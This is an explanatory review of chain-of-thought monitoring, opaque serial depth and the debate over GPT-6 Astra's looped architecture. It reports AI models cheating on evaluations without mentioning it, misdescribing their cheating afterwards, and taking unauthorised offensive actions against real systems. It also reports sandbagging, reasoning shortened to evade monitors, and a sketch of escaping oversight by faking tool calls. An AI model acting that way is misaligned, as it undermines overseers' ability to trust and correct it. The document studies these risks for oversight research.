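A monitor that reviews the log later can't rely on the same query, because c may no longer have a role. The system should therefore record the role alongside the wipe command. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends that stored evidence keep its source, version and uncertainty, because a summary can turn "not checked" into "verified".

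Such care matters most for notes that an agent carries from one context window to the next. Mouseli and Moayedi examined cases where a note correctly described a file as unlocked and a toggle then locked it. When Qwen3-8B didn't reason at the current step, it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its notes and in 10 without them. With both notes and current reasoning, it still made 21 unsafe moves. But in longer episodes of sixteen turns, keeping earlier reasoning lowered the violation rate from 4.6% to 1.7%, even though the agent reasoned at every step. The prompt always included the full history, so notes may matter more when an agent has lost access to the original events.

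Notes can also change which actions an agent treats as acceptable. *The Memory Trap* (2026) tested five Claude models with records of their own harmless earlier interactions. Sonnet 4.6 took unsafe actions less than 1% of the time without memory, about 33% of the time with raw transcripts and about 80% with notes. Fable 5 did so about 5% of the time with notes. The problem is overgeneralisation rather than outdated facts, so dating each note would not be enough to fix it.

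Even an accurate note does not help if the model fails to use it. Mozer and colleagues describe a game in which Gemini 3, with reasoning switched on, chose 42 as its secret number. When the player guessed 42, the model answered "lower", although its earlier choice was still in its input.

Recurrent layers would let a model update the state as it reads. Mozer and colleagues argue that looping a transformer's layers is not enough, because it only delays the point at which the model runs out of depth.

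There is little evidence from agents so far. Qwen3.5-9B combines ordinary attention with linear attention, a kind of recurrent layer, and it still often broke the lock rule when run without reasoning. It also differs from Qwen3-8B in other ways, so comparing the two models doesn't isolate the effect of the recurrent layers.

### Lost state and bad intent

Limits on state tracking can explain why an agent wipes server c because it believes c is the backup, but not why it would wipe a server it knows is the primary. Rerunning the agent with the correct fact stated just before the action can help distinguish the two cases. If the agent no longer wipes the server, it had probably lost track of which server was which. If it still does, the cause could be bad intent, but the lock experiment shows that a model may also fail to apply a rule to a state it has been given.

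*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) reports tests of this kind on Claude models that had broken into real systems during security exercises. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were a simulation. When the researchers edited the transcript to make it clearer that its surroundings were real, the model acknowledged more risk of harm but mostly behaved as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

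Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. This looks more like a bookkeeping error, and the model was much less likely to proceed when given more clues that nobody had authorised the attack. But it almost never questioned its assumption. Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and reckless pursuit of the task, and found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done.

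Biased reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Anthropic found that a new monitor, which reads a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced the monitor that the environment was simulated. A server monitor could make the same mistake if it accepted an agent's written statement that c was only a backup. To catch the error, the monitor would need to work out c's role from the log or get it from a record that the agent didn't write.

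## Experiments on whether written reasoning stays readable

An agent's written reasoning can mislead a monitor, but it can also reveal what the agent's actions don't show. Korbak and colleagues cite models that wrote "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage" when they misbehaved. They give two reasons to expect such openness. Models have to reason in text to complete hard tasks, and they tend to do so on easier tasks even though they don't need to.

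### Necessity and habit

Fixed depth can make written steps necessary, but it can't make them readable. Korbak and colleagues base their case for readability on habits models learn in pretraining, the stage in which they learn to predict human writing. Models also tend to reason in text on easier tasks out of habit.

| Claim | Basis | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Long reasoning must pass through text | Fixed depth | Designs that carry internal vectors from step to step |
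| People can read that text | Habits learned from human writing | Training that favours other ways of writing |
| Models write out reasoning they could do within their layers | Habits from training | Penalties on length, or a model's knowledge that a monitor is reading |

Korbak and colleagues leave open how much of monitoring's success so far comes from models needing to reason in writing and how much from their tendency to do so even when they don't need to. The tendency alone is enough to make monitoring worthwhile, because it lets a monitor catch some misconduct that nobody would otherwise notice. But when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking chain of thought is weak evidence that the model is harmless.

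### Rewards for the answer and for the text

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Developers of reasoning models usually reward only the final answer, but they sometimes also reward or penalise the chain of thought, for example to keep it short. Grading the chain of thought led models to hide their reasoning in some earlier experiments but did no harm in others.

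In 2026, a team that included Google DeepMind researchers proposed a way to predict which of these will happen. Their method divides the reward into one part that depends only on the output and another that depends only on the chain of thought. The output reward favours whatever computation produces good answers, and the text reward favours certain words. The effect on monitoring depends on whether those words can describe that computation.

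| Relation between the two rewards | Definition | Example of a text reward | Predicted effect on monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | Text that earns a high reward can't describe the computation that the output reward favours | A penalty for mentioning cheating, when cheating earns a high output reward | Falls |
| Orthogonal | Some text earns a high reward and also describes the computation | A reward for writing only in capitals | Stays the same |
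| Aligned | Text that earns a high reward also leads to better answers | A reward for sound reasoning steps | May improve |

Suppose a coding model gets a reward when its program passes a set of tests and a penalty when a monitor finds it planning to cheat on them. If cheating is the easiest way to pass, the model gets the most reward by cheating while writing about something else. A reward for writing in capitals doesn't push the model to hide its plan, because it can write the plan in capitals.

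The team tested these predictions on two tasks. In one, the model put a backdoor into a program, and the monitor looked for reasoning about the backdoor. In the other, the model followed a sequence of coin flips to work out the final state, and the monitor looked for reasoning about coins.

On the coin task, an in-conflict length penalty led the model to abbreviate its reasoning. It still solved the task, but a reader could no longer be sure what the text was about. Across both tasks, monitorability collapsed under in-conflict rewards and stayed high under orthogonal and aligned ones.

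So text that a model relies on doesn't have to be readable. With a single coin, each step has to record only one bit. A chain such as "h t t h" can record the same information as four sentences about a coin, but it could equally describe a light switch or the lock on a file. As with the plant names that stood for arrangements of cups, a monitor probably can't decode the chain without information about what the model is tracking.

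Tracking one coin is the parity problem, which a fixed number of layers can solve in principle, so the coin task does not show that the abbreviations were strictly necessary. The five-cup task would be a stricter test. It needs at most 120 different symbols, so a length penalty could encourage abbreviations there too.

Not every length penalty conflicts with clear writing. A limit of ten words per flip leaves room for "the coin now shows tails", but a limit of one letter doesn't. To tell before training whether a penalty will conflict, a developer has to know which computation the output reward will favour. That is difficult when the developer is worried that the model will cheat in a way nobody foresaw.

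### How easily readable text disappears

In-conflict rewards were much harder to optimise than the other two kinds, which the team attributes to a strong initial tendency toward clear reasoning. *Training Qwen-1.5B with a CoT legibility penalty* describes an attempt to overcome that tendency. The experiment used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for correct answers to mathematics problems and for chains of thought that didn't look like mathematics a person could follow. When the judge of readability was strong enough, the model produced no reasoning that was both unreadable and useful, even after roughly 4,000 training steps and a billion generated tokens.

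The results may differ from those on the coin task because the model can't move from clear to unreadable text as gradually. It can shorten its notes on a coin a little at a time, and every version still works. A private code for algebra has to represent many different intermediate results, and a half-finished code may earn no reward. A larger model, or much longer training, might still find a code that works.

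Unreadable text can also appear when nobody rewards it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 learned to write phrases such as "disclaim disclaim synergy customizing illusions". A comment in the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours* attributes this to drift, since nothing in training encouraged o3 to keep a human style. On that view, the strange words aren't an efficient code, and some may not contribute to the reasoning at all. They still make it harder for a monitor to find the parts that matter.

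Developers can also grade the text by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward function during Claude Mythos's training. The same error affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. By the reasoning above, the damage depends on what the reward function favoured. If it penalised text about misconduct while the misconduct itself still earned a high output reward, the models learned to leave such text out. If the two rewards didn't conflict, the error may have done little harm.

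### Measuring monitorability

A chain of thought can be inadequate for monitoring because it lacks the relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, point out that some omissions are harmless. A model multiplying long numbers can leave out that 2 × 2 = 4, because any competent monitor knows it. A monitor therefore doesn't need a complete record of the computation.

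In *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) had a language model grade written reasoning separately for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored well on both. But a convincing justification invented after the fact could also score well, since a reader could follow it to the same answer. Emmons and colleagues present their method as a complement to tests against models that try to evade monitoring.

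OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) tests whether a monitor can draw correct conclusions about what a model did. Its suite contains 13 evaluations of three kinds across 24 environments.

| Kind of test | Example | Question for the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Researchers add a hint to a question | Did the hint influence the answer? |
| Process | A mathematics problem has only a few possible solutions | Which one did the model use? |
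| Outcome property | A program can check whether the model cheated on a coding task | Did the model cheat? |

The score, called g-mean², is the square of the geometric mean of two rates, which is simply their product:

g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80% of cheating runs and clears 90% of honest ones scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every run scores 0 because it clears no honest ones, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

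Intervention tests need to correct for runs in which a model may have chosen the hinted answer even without the hint. Suppose it chooses that answer in 6 of 30 runs without the hint and in 18 of 30 with it. The hint then accounts for about 12 of the 18, so even a perfect monitor should find the hint's influence in only about two thirds of those 18 runs.

With so few runs, chance can make a useless hint look effective. This once made monitorability seem to fall late in a reinforcement learning run, in a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). Guan and colleagues found that the model was mostly getting questions wrong, often without choosing the hinted wrong answer, so there was no sandbagging for the monitor to detect. They now use 60% of the runs to select questions on which the hint has a clear effect, and compute the score from the remaining runs. From about step 600, too few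 questions passed this check to give a reliable score.

### Longer reasoning, more training and larger models

Most of the frontier reasoning models that OpenAI tested in 2025 were fairly monitorable. Monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than those that saw only actions and outputs, and longer chains made models easier to monitor. But monitorability scores were very low on one test of sycophancy, in which a model adjusts its answer to please the user.

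Monitorability changed little over two large reinforcement learning runs, apart from an improvement in the early steps. Two runs can't rule out a decline with more training or a different method. OpenAI's later *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, mostly because it writes shorter chains of thought that leave out evidence.

To study the effect of size, OpenAI trained a family of models whose pretraining compute varied by a factor of about 100, with the larger ones both deeper and wider. A small model that reasoned at length could nearly match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra compute this takes a "monitorability tax". The result fits the depth argument, because a deeper model can do more computation between one written token and the next. But width and training compute grew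 along with depth, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of depth. OpenAI also trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one didn't fit the trend.

Mild wording can make cheating harder for a monitor to recognise, even when the reasoning is easy to read and contains the relevant information. In a coding test with impossible requirements, Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary code organisation, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a constraint. OpenAI doesn't regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

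### Readable reasoning that monitors misjudge

More capable monitors generally did better in OpenAI's tests, and reasoning monitors improved when they reasoned for longer. Developers may still want to use a weaker model they trust to monitor a stronger one they don't. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, argue for assessing a reasoning model partly by how well weaker models can work with its reasoning.

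A capable monitor can misjudge a model's written analysis even when the text is clear. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave a jury of three OpenAI models some code, another model's analysis of the code's security flaws, and the reference answer. The jury had to label each analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. For analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, 42% of the jury's labels were right, while labelling every analysis correct would have scored 53%. Across all three models it judged, the jury labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

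In one analysis, the DeepSeek model claimed that null characters inside a string would make a program reserve too little memory for a copy. The jury wrongly accepted this claim. The function that measures the string and the functions that copy it all stop at the first null character, so the program copies no more than it measured. The jury could read every step of the claim in plain language. Human reviewers with the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was hard but feasible.

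In a second case study by Li and colleagues, the monitor correctly identified which answers had changed after a hint that appealed to authority. A simple rule that used only the final answers did just as well, so the monitor's success is no evidence that the reasoning text helped.

### Control over the chain of thought

A model that can change its written reasoning on request might also be able to change it to mislead a monitor. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* introduces CoT-Control, a set of more than 13,000 tasks that measure how well models follow such requests. Each task pairs an ordinary problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as using only lowercase letters, avoiding certain keywords or adding a given word to every sentence. The score is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction.

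The 13 models in the first study scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Many wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, then kept breaking it. Larger models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning reduced it. In one small Olmo model, reinforcement learning on mathematics cut the score to less than a tenth of what it had been. Telling models that a monitor was reading raised their scores slightly.

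OpenAI concluded that models' control over their chain of thought was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it didn't know why the scores were low. The scores have since risen sharply, and GPT-6 Astra complied in 60.9% of chains of around 1,000 tokens. In Astra's case, reinforcement learning increased control. Low control therefore depended on the particular models and their training, and fixed depth gives no reason to expect it to last.

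A high score does not by itself mean that a model can hide reasoning it needs. Many of the instructions don't restrict what the reasoning can say, since lowercase text can describe a computation as well as any other. In one of OpenAI's examples, Astra was told to alternate capital and small letters in a physics problem. It complied, and its calculation remained easy to follow. In another, Astra was told to think about something else during a history question. It wrote about sunlight on a desk and then answered correctly, but the question probably took only a lookup or two, so the model may not have needed the chain of thought.

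### What models leave unsaid when they cheat

Cheating often takes little reasoning too. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* examines tests in which models must find a hidden string in a simulated computer system without breaking set rules. A language model checked each run for actions that broke them, such as searching the internet for the solution or attacking a system that wasn't part of the test. Every model tried to cheat at least sometimes, and the rate didn't consistently rise or fall with capability.

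The models' chains of thought often didn't mention the cheating. Claude Opus 4.7 rarely produced any reasoning for the cheating action, because it adjusts how much it writes for each action. In other cases, a model's reasoning discussed whether an action would be cheating, and the model then took it anyway. AISI doesn't assume that models intend to deceive when they cheat, and a model that sees nothing wrong with an action has no particular reason to discuss it.

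Asking the models afterwards was also unreliable. They didn't consistently acknowledge what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. OpenAI had more success with follow-up questions when the monitor could also read the reasoning that led to the reply. The replies alone helped less, so models seem to reveal more in their reasoning than they tell the user. These results are preliminary, and the method works only if the model writes something informative in response to the follow-up.

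### Which misconduct leaves a trace

Misconduct has to leave a trace in text when it depends on more sequential steps than the model can do in one pass. Korbak and colleagues think many of the most severe risks are likely to require that many steps, especially those that involve planning ahead and avoiding detection. Their examples include sabotage and a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. Many other kinds of misconduct take only one short decision.

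| Misconduct | Sequential reasoning needed | Most likely evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Planning a long sabotage operation | Much | Chain of thought, notes and tool calls |
| Knowingly wiping a live server | Little | The action, checked against a record of the server's role |
| Looking up a test's solution online | Little | The search in the log |
| Changing an answer to please a user | Little | Different answers when the user's opinion changes |
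| Deliberately failing a test | Little beyond what the test itself needs | A better result under other conditions |

Actions reveal the second and third kinds even if the chain of thought is empty. OpenAI expects that in many cases highly destructive actions will be incriminating enough on their own. Sandbagging is harder to detect because a deliberate wrong answer can look identical to an honest mistake. A model that has worked out the right answer needs only one more step to give a different one, and no theorem shows that it has to write that step down.

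An agent can carry out even a long plan without writing it in the chain of thought, by putting its intermediate results in files, tool calls or its final output. It may also split the plan into many short decisions, each based on what it then finds in the environment. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought could therefore miss work visible elsewhere in the record.

GPT-6 Astra sometimes avoided detection when OpenAI instructed it to, but OpenAI found no sign that it could hide reasoning it needed inside unrelated text. OpenAI therefore expects evasion to be a risk mainly on tasks that a model can complete without a chain of thought. The coin experiment suggests a further risk on longer tasks, because training can make the necessary text unreadable even if the model isn't trying to hide anything.

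## Measuring how much reasoning an architecture can do unwritten

How much a model can do without a chain of thought depends partly on its architecture, which limits how many steps it can take in sequence between one written token and the next. The number of layers is only a rough measure of that limit, and it doesn't account for designs that carry internal vectors from token to token. In March 2026, Google DeepMind researchers proposed a measure called opaque serial depth that addresses both problems.

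### Opaque serial depth

Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a system can do without passing through a step people can read. To measure it, Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat everything the system does, from prompt to answer, as one circuit and mark some points in it as readable. In an ordinary language model, these are the input tokens and every token the model writes. Each readable point is computed from earlier ones. The circuit depth of that computation is the depth of the shallowest reasonably sized circuit that can do it, and the largest of these depths is the system's opaque serial depth.

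Each gate counts as one step. A gate either combines two numbers, such as by adding them, multiplying them or taking their maximum, or applies a function to a single number. Adding n numbers therefore takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the count with a network that has one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

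| Part of the network | Multiply | Add | ReLU | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The first hidden layer has only one input, so it has nothing to add up. The later parts each add four numbers, which takes two steps, so the total is nine.

Nine is only an upper bound, because a shallower circuit can compute the same function. This network's output is a piecewise linear function of a single number, which the rules allow as one gate, so the true depth is 1. A language model has far too many inputs to be reduced to one gate this way, but a shallower circuit may still exist, and finding the shallowest one is generally intractable. The published figures for real models are therefore upper bounds too.

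Brown-Cohen and colleagues worked out bounds by hand for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. T is the number of tokens in the input.

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At the longest input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

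In the 1B model, 22 of the 26 layers look back only 512 tokens, so a longer input doesn't make them deeper. The other four attend to the whole input. Each of them adds up values from all T tokens twice, once for the softmax and once for the weighted average. Each sum takes log₂ T steps, so the four layers together contribute the 8 log₂ T term. Doubling the input adds eight steps to a total of more than 4,000.

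Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that estimates any network's depth from its code in a few seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than the hand calculations. The program gave a depth of 4,096 for a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. The two models use similar amounts of computation per token, and the researchers conclude that mixture-of-experts designs are probably shallower. But much of the difference comes from the mixture-of-experts model having fewer layers (28 against 48).

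### NLS depth

The result depends heavily on which steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that decision to the user. They suggest checking whether people can answer questions about the model's reasoning from the step alone, or looking at what training optimised the step to do. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, turn the idea about training into a fixed test. Their paper, which the AI safety organisation Redwood Research published in November after a blog version in September, calls a step "natural-language-rooted" if it meets three conditions:

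- The model first learned to produce this kind of output by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Practically every token it can output at this step got its meaning from that training.
- The developer has not altered the model so that it treats the tokens as some other kind of data.

Training must also not pass gradients back through the tokens. Gradients measure how changes to each internal number would affect the final result, so training could use them to make the tokens more useful to later layers, regardless of what the tokens mean to people.

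NLS depth (natural-language-rooted node-separated depth) is the opaque serial depth that results when only steps that meet these conditions count as readable. Text can meet the conditions and still be impossible to follow. A model that drifts into writing "h t t h" under a length penalty keeps the same NLS depth, because ordinary reinforcement learning never disqualifies a step. But a developer who deliberately trained a model to store its internal vectors as strings of plant names would break the third condition. Because NLS depth doesn't depend on what the model ends up writing, a developer can calculate it before training starts.

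Sheffield and colleagues also count steps differently. Their gates can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers, with the model's weights built in, and a circuit may have at most 10²⁶ gates. A unit that multiplies two inputs by weights, adds the results and applies ReLU takes three steps under Google DeepMind's rules but only one under Redwood's, because its output is a function of two numbers. Redwood's rules also allow two 16-bit values to share one 32-bit number, so the first gate in a long sum can add four values.

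With these rules, the bound for Gemma 3 1B at its longest input is 1,954, less than half of Google DeepMind's 4,490. Both methods treat the model's written tokens as readable, so the difference comes from how they count and how far they simplify the circuit. Figures from the two methods therefore can't be compared with each other. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that developers report depth as a multiple of a well-known open model's depth, with both calculated the same way.

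For a standard transformer, they give an approximate formula:

NLS depth ≈ L(4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

L is the number of layers, d the number of entries in each token's vector (the width), and S the number of tokens in the context. ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The logarithms come from the long sums in attention and the feed-forward networks.

Take a model with 60 layers, a width of 8,192 and a context of 131,072 tokens. Since log₂ 8,192 is 13 and log₂ 131,072 is 17, each layer has a depth of 4 × 13 + 17 + 17 = 86, and the whole model has a depth of 5,160. Some changes matter much more than others:

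| Change | NLS depth |
|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Double the context | 5,220 |
| Double the width | 5,400 |
| Run all the layers twice for each token | 10,320 |

For Gemma 3 1B, the formula gives 1,976, close to the 1,954 from the detailed calculation.

Ordinary scaling adds depth slowly. Across open models, Sheffield and colleagues found that depth grew roughly as the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses for each token. If that trend continues and training compute keeps growing fivefold each year, they expect depth to double every three to four years. No open model that reasons in text had an NLS depth above 17,000.

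### How much depth each architecture adds

For a model that reasons in text, writing more doesn't increase opaque serial depth, because every written token restarts the count. The same is true if the model summarises its context in text, keeps written notes or exchanges written messages with other agents. Depth grows quickly when a design lets information bypass the text.

The table applies Redwood's method to variants of the 60-layer model.

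| Architecture | What determines the longest unreadable path | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | One forward pass | 5,160 |
| Hybrid with linear recurrent layers | One forward pass, with somewhat deeper layers | Moderately above 5,160 |
| Looped transformer, four loops | Forward pass × loops | 20,640 |
| Latent chain of thought, 1,000 steps | Forward pass × latent steps | 5,160,000 |
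| Persistent opaque memory | Longest chain of memories, each built on the last | No limit set by layers and context |

The two methods seem to give conflicting depths for recurrent layers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues follow the path through a recurrent network as it normally runs, one token after another, so its depth grows in proportion to the number of tokens. With 131,072 tokens, the path has more than 131,000 sequential updates. But a linear recurrent layer such as DeltaNet multiplies its memory by a matrix at each token. Because matrix multiplication is associative, a circuit can combine the updates in pairs, which takes 17 rounds. Depth is defined by the shallowest circuit, so Sheffield and colleagues count only a moderate increase for these layers. Older recurrent networks apply a non-linear function at every step, and no such general shortcut is known for them.

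Kimi K3, a large open model with layers of this linear type, has considerably more NLS depth per layer than standard transformers. Sheffield and colleagues find this somewhat concerning, but less concerning than if the same depth came from ordinary stacked layers.

A looped transformer reuses some or all of its layers, which adds depth without adding weights. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) found that on many reasoning tasks, a model with k layers looped L times could match or beat a model with kL separate layers. The model still produces a readable token after its last loop, so the longest unreadable path ends there. One variant removes that limit by letting different loops share stored attention data. An early loop at one token can then use what a late loop computed at the previous token, so the path can run through the whole text without passing through a written token.

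In latent chain of thought, which Meta's COCONUT uses, the model feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input instead of choosing a token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume in their depth estimate that these vectors are unreadable, but they note that tools like the logit lens might be able to read them, in which case the depth would be much lower.

A less extreme design feeds a weighted blend of several likely tokens back into the model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count the blend as readable, since it consists of ordinary tokens and the training hasn't changed, but Sheffield and colleagues count it as opaque because the model never saw blends in pretraining. Over 1,000 steps of reasoning, counting the blend as opaque makes the measured depth 1,000 times greater.

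Persistent memory can extend the path further. Suppose an agent stores a vector at the end of each session and reads it at the start of the next. After 100 sessions, the stored vector can depend on a chain of unreadable computation spanning all of them. If the agent stores a written note instead, the count of unwritten steps restarts with each session.

A shallow path between readable steps doesn't guarantee that the steps form an understandable argument. A text diffusion model writes a whole draft at once and then revises it repeatedly. If only text passes from draft to draft, the model counts as shallow under both methods, but its answer might change from 8 in one draft to 7 in the next with no explanation. Some diffusion models, including Google's DiffusionGemma, also pass vectors between drafts, so under Redwood's rules their depth grows with the number of revisions.

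### GPT-6 Astra

Opaque serial depth became a public issue in the week of 3 September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Shortly before the release, The Information reported that part of Astra used "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026) describes the reaction in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network called the choice "potentially reckless" and pointed out that investigators had relied on chains of thought to reconstruct a July incident in which several OpenAI models attacked the company Hugging Face on their own initiative.

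Others worried more about the precedent than about Astra itself. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, warned that other companies might take the technique further even if OpenAI didn't.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph for OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He also said that chain-of-thought monitoring was fragile and getting weaker, but for reasons that did not depend on architecture.

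That statement rules out the extreme designs in the table, but it doesn't give an absolute depth because OpenAI has not published GPT-4's. It also doesn't show how much deeper Astra is than the model before it. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best earlier models may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessor.

*How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that the number of loops might work like a "dial" that OpenAI has set low for now and could easily turn up. An ordinary transformer has no such dial, because adding layers means more training. Huginn, a looped research model with 3.5 billion parameters, used an average of 32 loops in training and could use 64 when tested. Larger models have used fewer. According to a literature summary that Claude Fable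 wrote for the post, Ouro used four loops, and Loopie, the largest at 20 billion parameters, used two. Very high loop counts may therefore not be worthwhile in large models, though nobody has published a test at Astra's scale. The post guesses that Astra uses three or four.

The machine learning researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that reusing layers in a loop adds computation before each token, just as extra layers do. It doesn't hide anything the model would otherwise write, although some reports suggested that looping would replace the chain of thought. Like any larger model, a looped model may need to write fewer steps.

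According to OpenAI's system card, Astra writes a chain of thought, but it is shorter and less informative than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Monitors that read only the chain of thought and monitors that read everything both did worse on Astra at most lengths, while monitors that saw only its actions did better. Astra also had far more control over its chain of thought than its predecessors. At one length, GPT-5.5 followed 1.7% of instructions about its reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol followed 16.1%, and Astra followed 60.9%.

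In one test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy server. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack. When a message told Astra that such a monitor was watching, without asking it to hide anything, Astra wrote much less and the monitor missed some attacks. Astra wrote no reasoning during some successful attacks, even at the highest reasoning settings. A monitor that also saw Astra's actions still caught every successful attack.

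AISI measured what Astra can do without written reasoning, and OpenAI published the results in the system card. On mathematics competition problems, Astra's 50% time horizon in a single forward pass was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) quotes Greenblatt as saying that Astra seems to solve hard competition problems "entirely in its head". AISI had little time for testing and cautions that the estimate may be too high if some problems were in Astra's training data. OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number, where a model can't write out its working in the answer.

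Harder calculations still had to go through text. OpenAI gave Astra programming tasks and asked it to secretly solve an unrelated mathematics problem and hide the answer in its code. The problems normally took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens of output. It solved some of them, but a monitor that read the full record always noticed. The depth argument of Korbak and colleagues predicts this result, though the amount of work that fits into one pass has grown.

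The cause of the fall in monitorability is not established. Short chains of thought explain most of it, but it is unclear why they are short. Extra depth would let Astra do more computation before each token and write less, but so would training that made better use of the same depth. OpenAI says it is quite confident that architecture does not explain Astra's increased control over its chain of thought. It has not said this about Astra's increased ability to work without a chain of thought, though it found that the two abilities are correlated. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause of the fall unclear and consider added depth a possible major factor. To separate the explanations, OpenAI would have to compare models that differ in depth but not in training, and it has published no such comparison.

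OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. Zvi Mowshowitz's review of its system card that month quotes OpenAI's finding that the new model was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. The model also showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, so its good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. These results continue the trend but don't identify its cause.

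### What a limit on depth can and cannot establish

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving doubts that a limit in the hundreds of layers offers much protection. He asked experts in circuit complexity, and they all thought a bound on depth helps only if it is "*very low*".

A tree of two-input gates needs 17 levels to combine 131,072 inputs. The 60-layer model has a depth of 5,160, enough for about 300 such trees in sequence. Problems with fast parallel methods, such as the five-cup game, need only a few such trees. The result that places fixed-depth transformers in TC0 is about how depth grows with input size, so it doesn't imply that 5,160 steps is few.

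Fabien Roger, another safety researcher, had proposed a limit of 100,000 serial operations for models that rely mainly on text. Such a limit means little unless it also specifies how to count operations, because different methods give very different results. Roger counts about 400 operations per forward pass for GPT-3, so the limit would allow 250 passes between readable tokens. Redwood's formula puts the depth of GPT-3, which has 96 layers and a width of 12,288, at about 8,000, so the same limit would allow only about 12 passes.

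The Hugging Face incident suggests that a model may need less hidden reasoning to escape oversight than researchers had assumed. *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* argues that a model only has to find a way to fake its tool calls, because it can then use the fake calls to hide further reasoning and actions. It doesn't have to plan the whole escape in one pass.

Sheffield and colleagues want to detect changes of architecture, such as a switch to latent chain of thought that multiplies depth by 1,000. They don't claim that any particular depth is safe. A rough measure is enough to detect changes that large, but it is much less useful in a case like Astra, where a twofold or threefold change may or may not matter.

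Depth is also a poor guide to what a model has learned to do. Many tracking failures in small and medium-sized models occur on tasks that need far fewer layers than the models have. A model can have a high depth for trivial reasons. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large open model, runs a simple normalisation procedure twice in each of its 61 layers. Each run adds about 100 steps, or about 12,200 in total. But the procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't contain hidden planning. Sheffield and colleagues call this a flaw in their definition of depth.

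Tests of what models can do without written reasoning measure the relevant ability more directly than depth does, but a model may not try hard when it has to answer immediately, or it may underperform on purpose. Extensive fine-tuning can overcome this, but it may also teach the model the skill being tested. Developers also can't test a model before it exists, though they can calculate its depth from the design. The two kinds of evidence are most useful together. Astra's time horizon without written reasoning rose almost ninefold while its depth stayed within a factor of two of GPT-4's, so depth alone would have given little warning of the increase.

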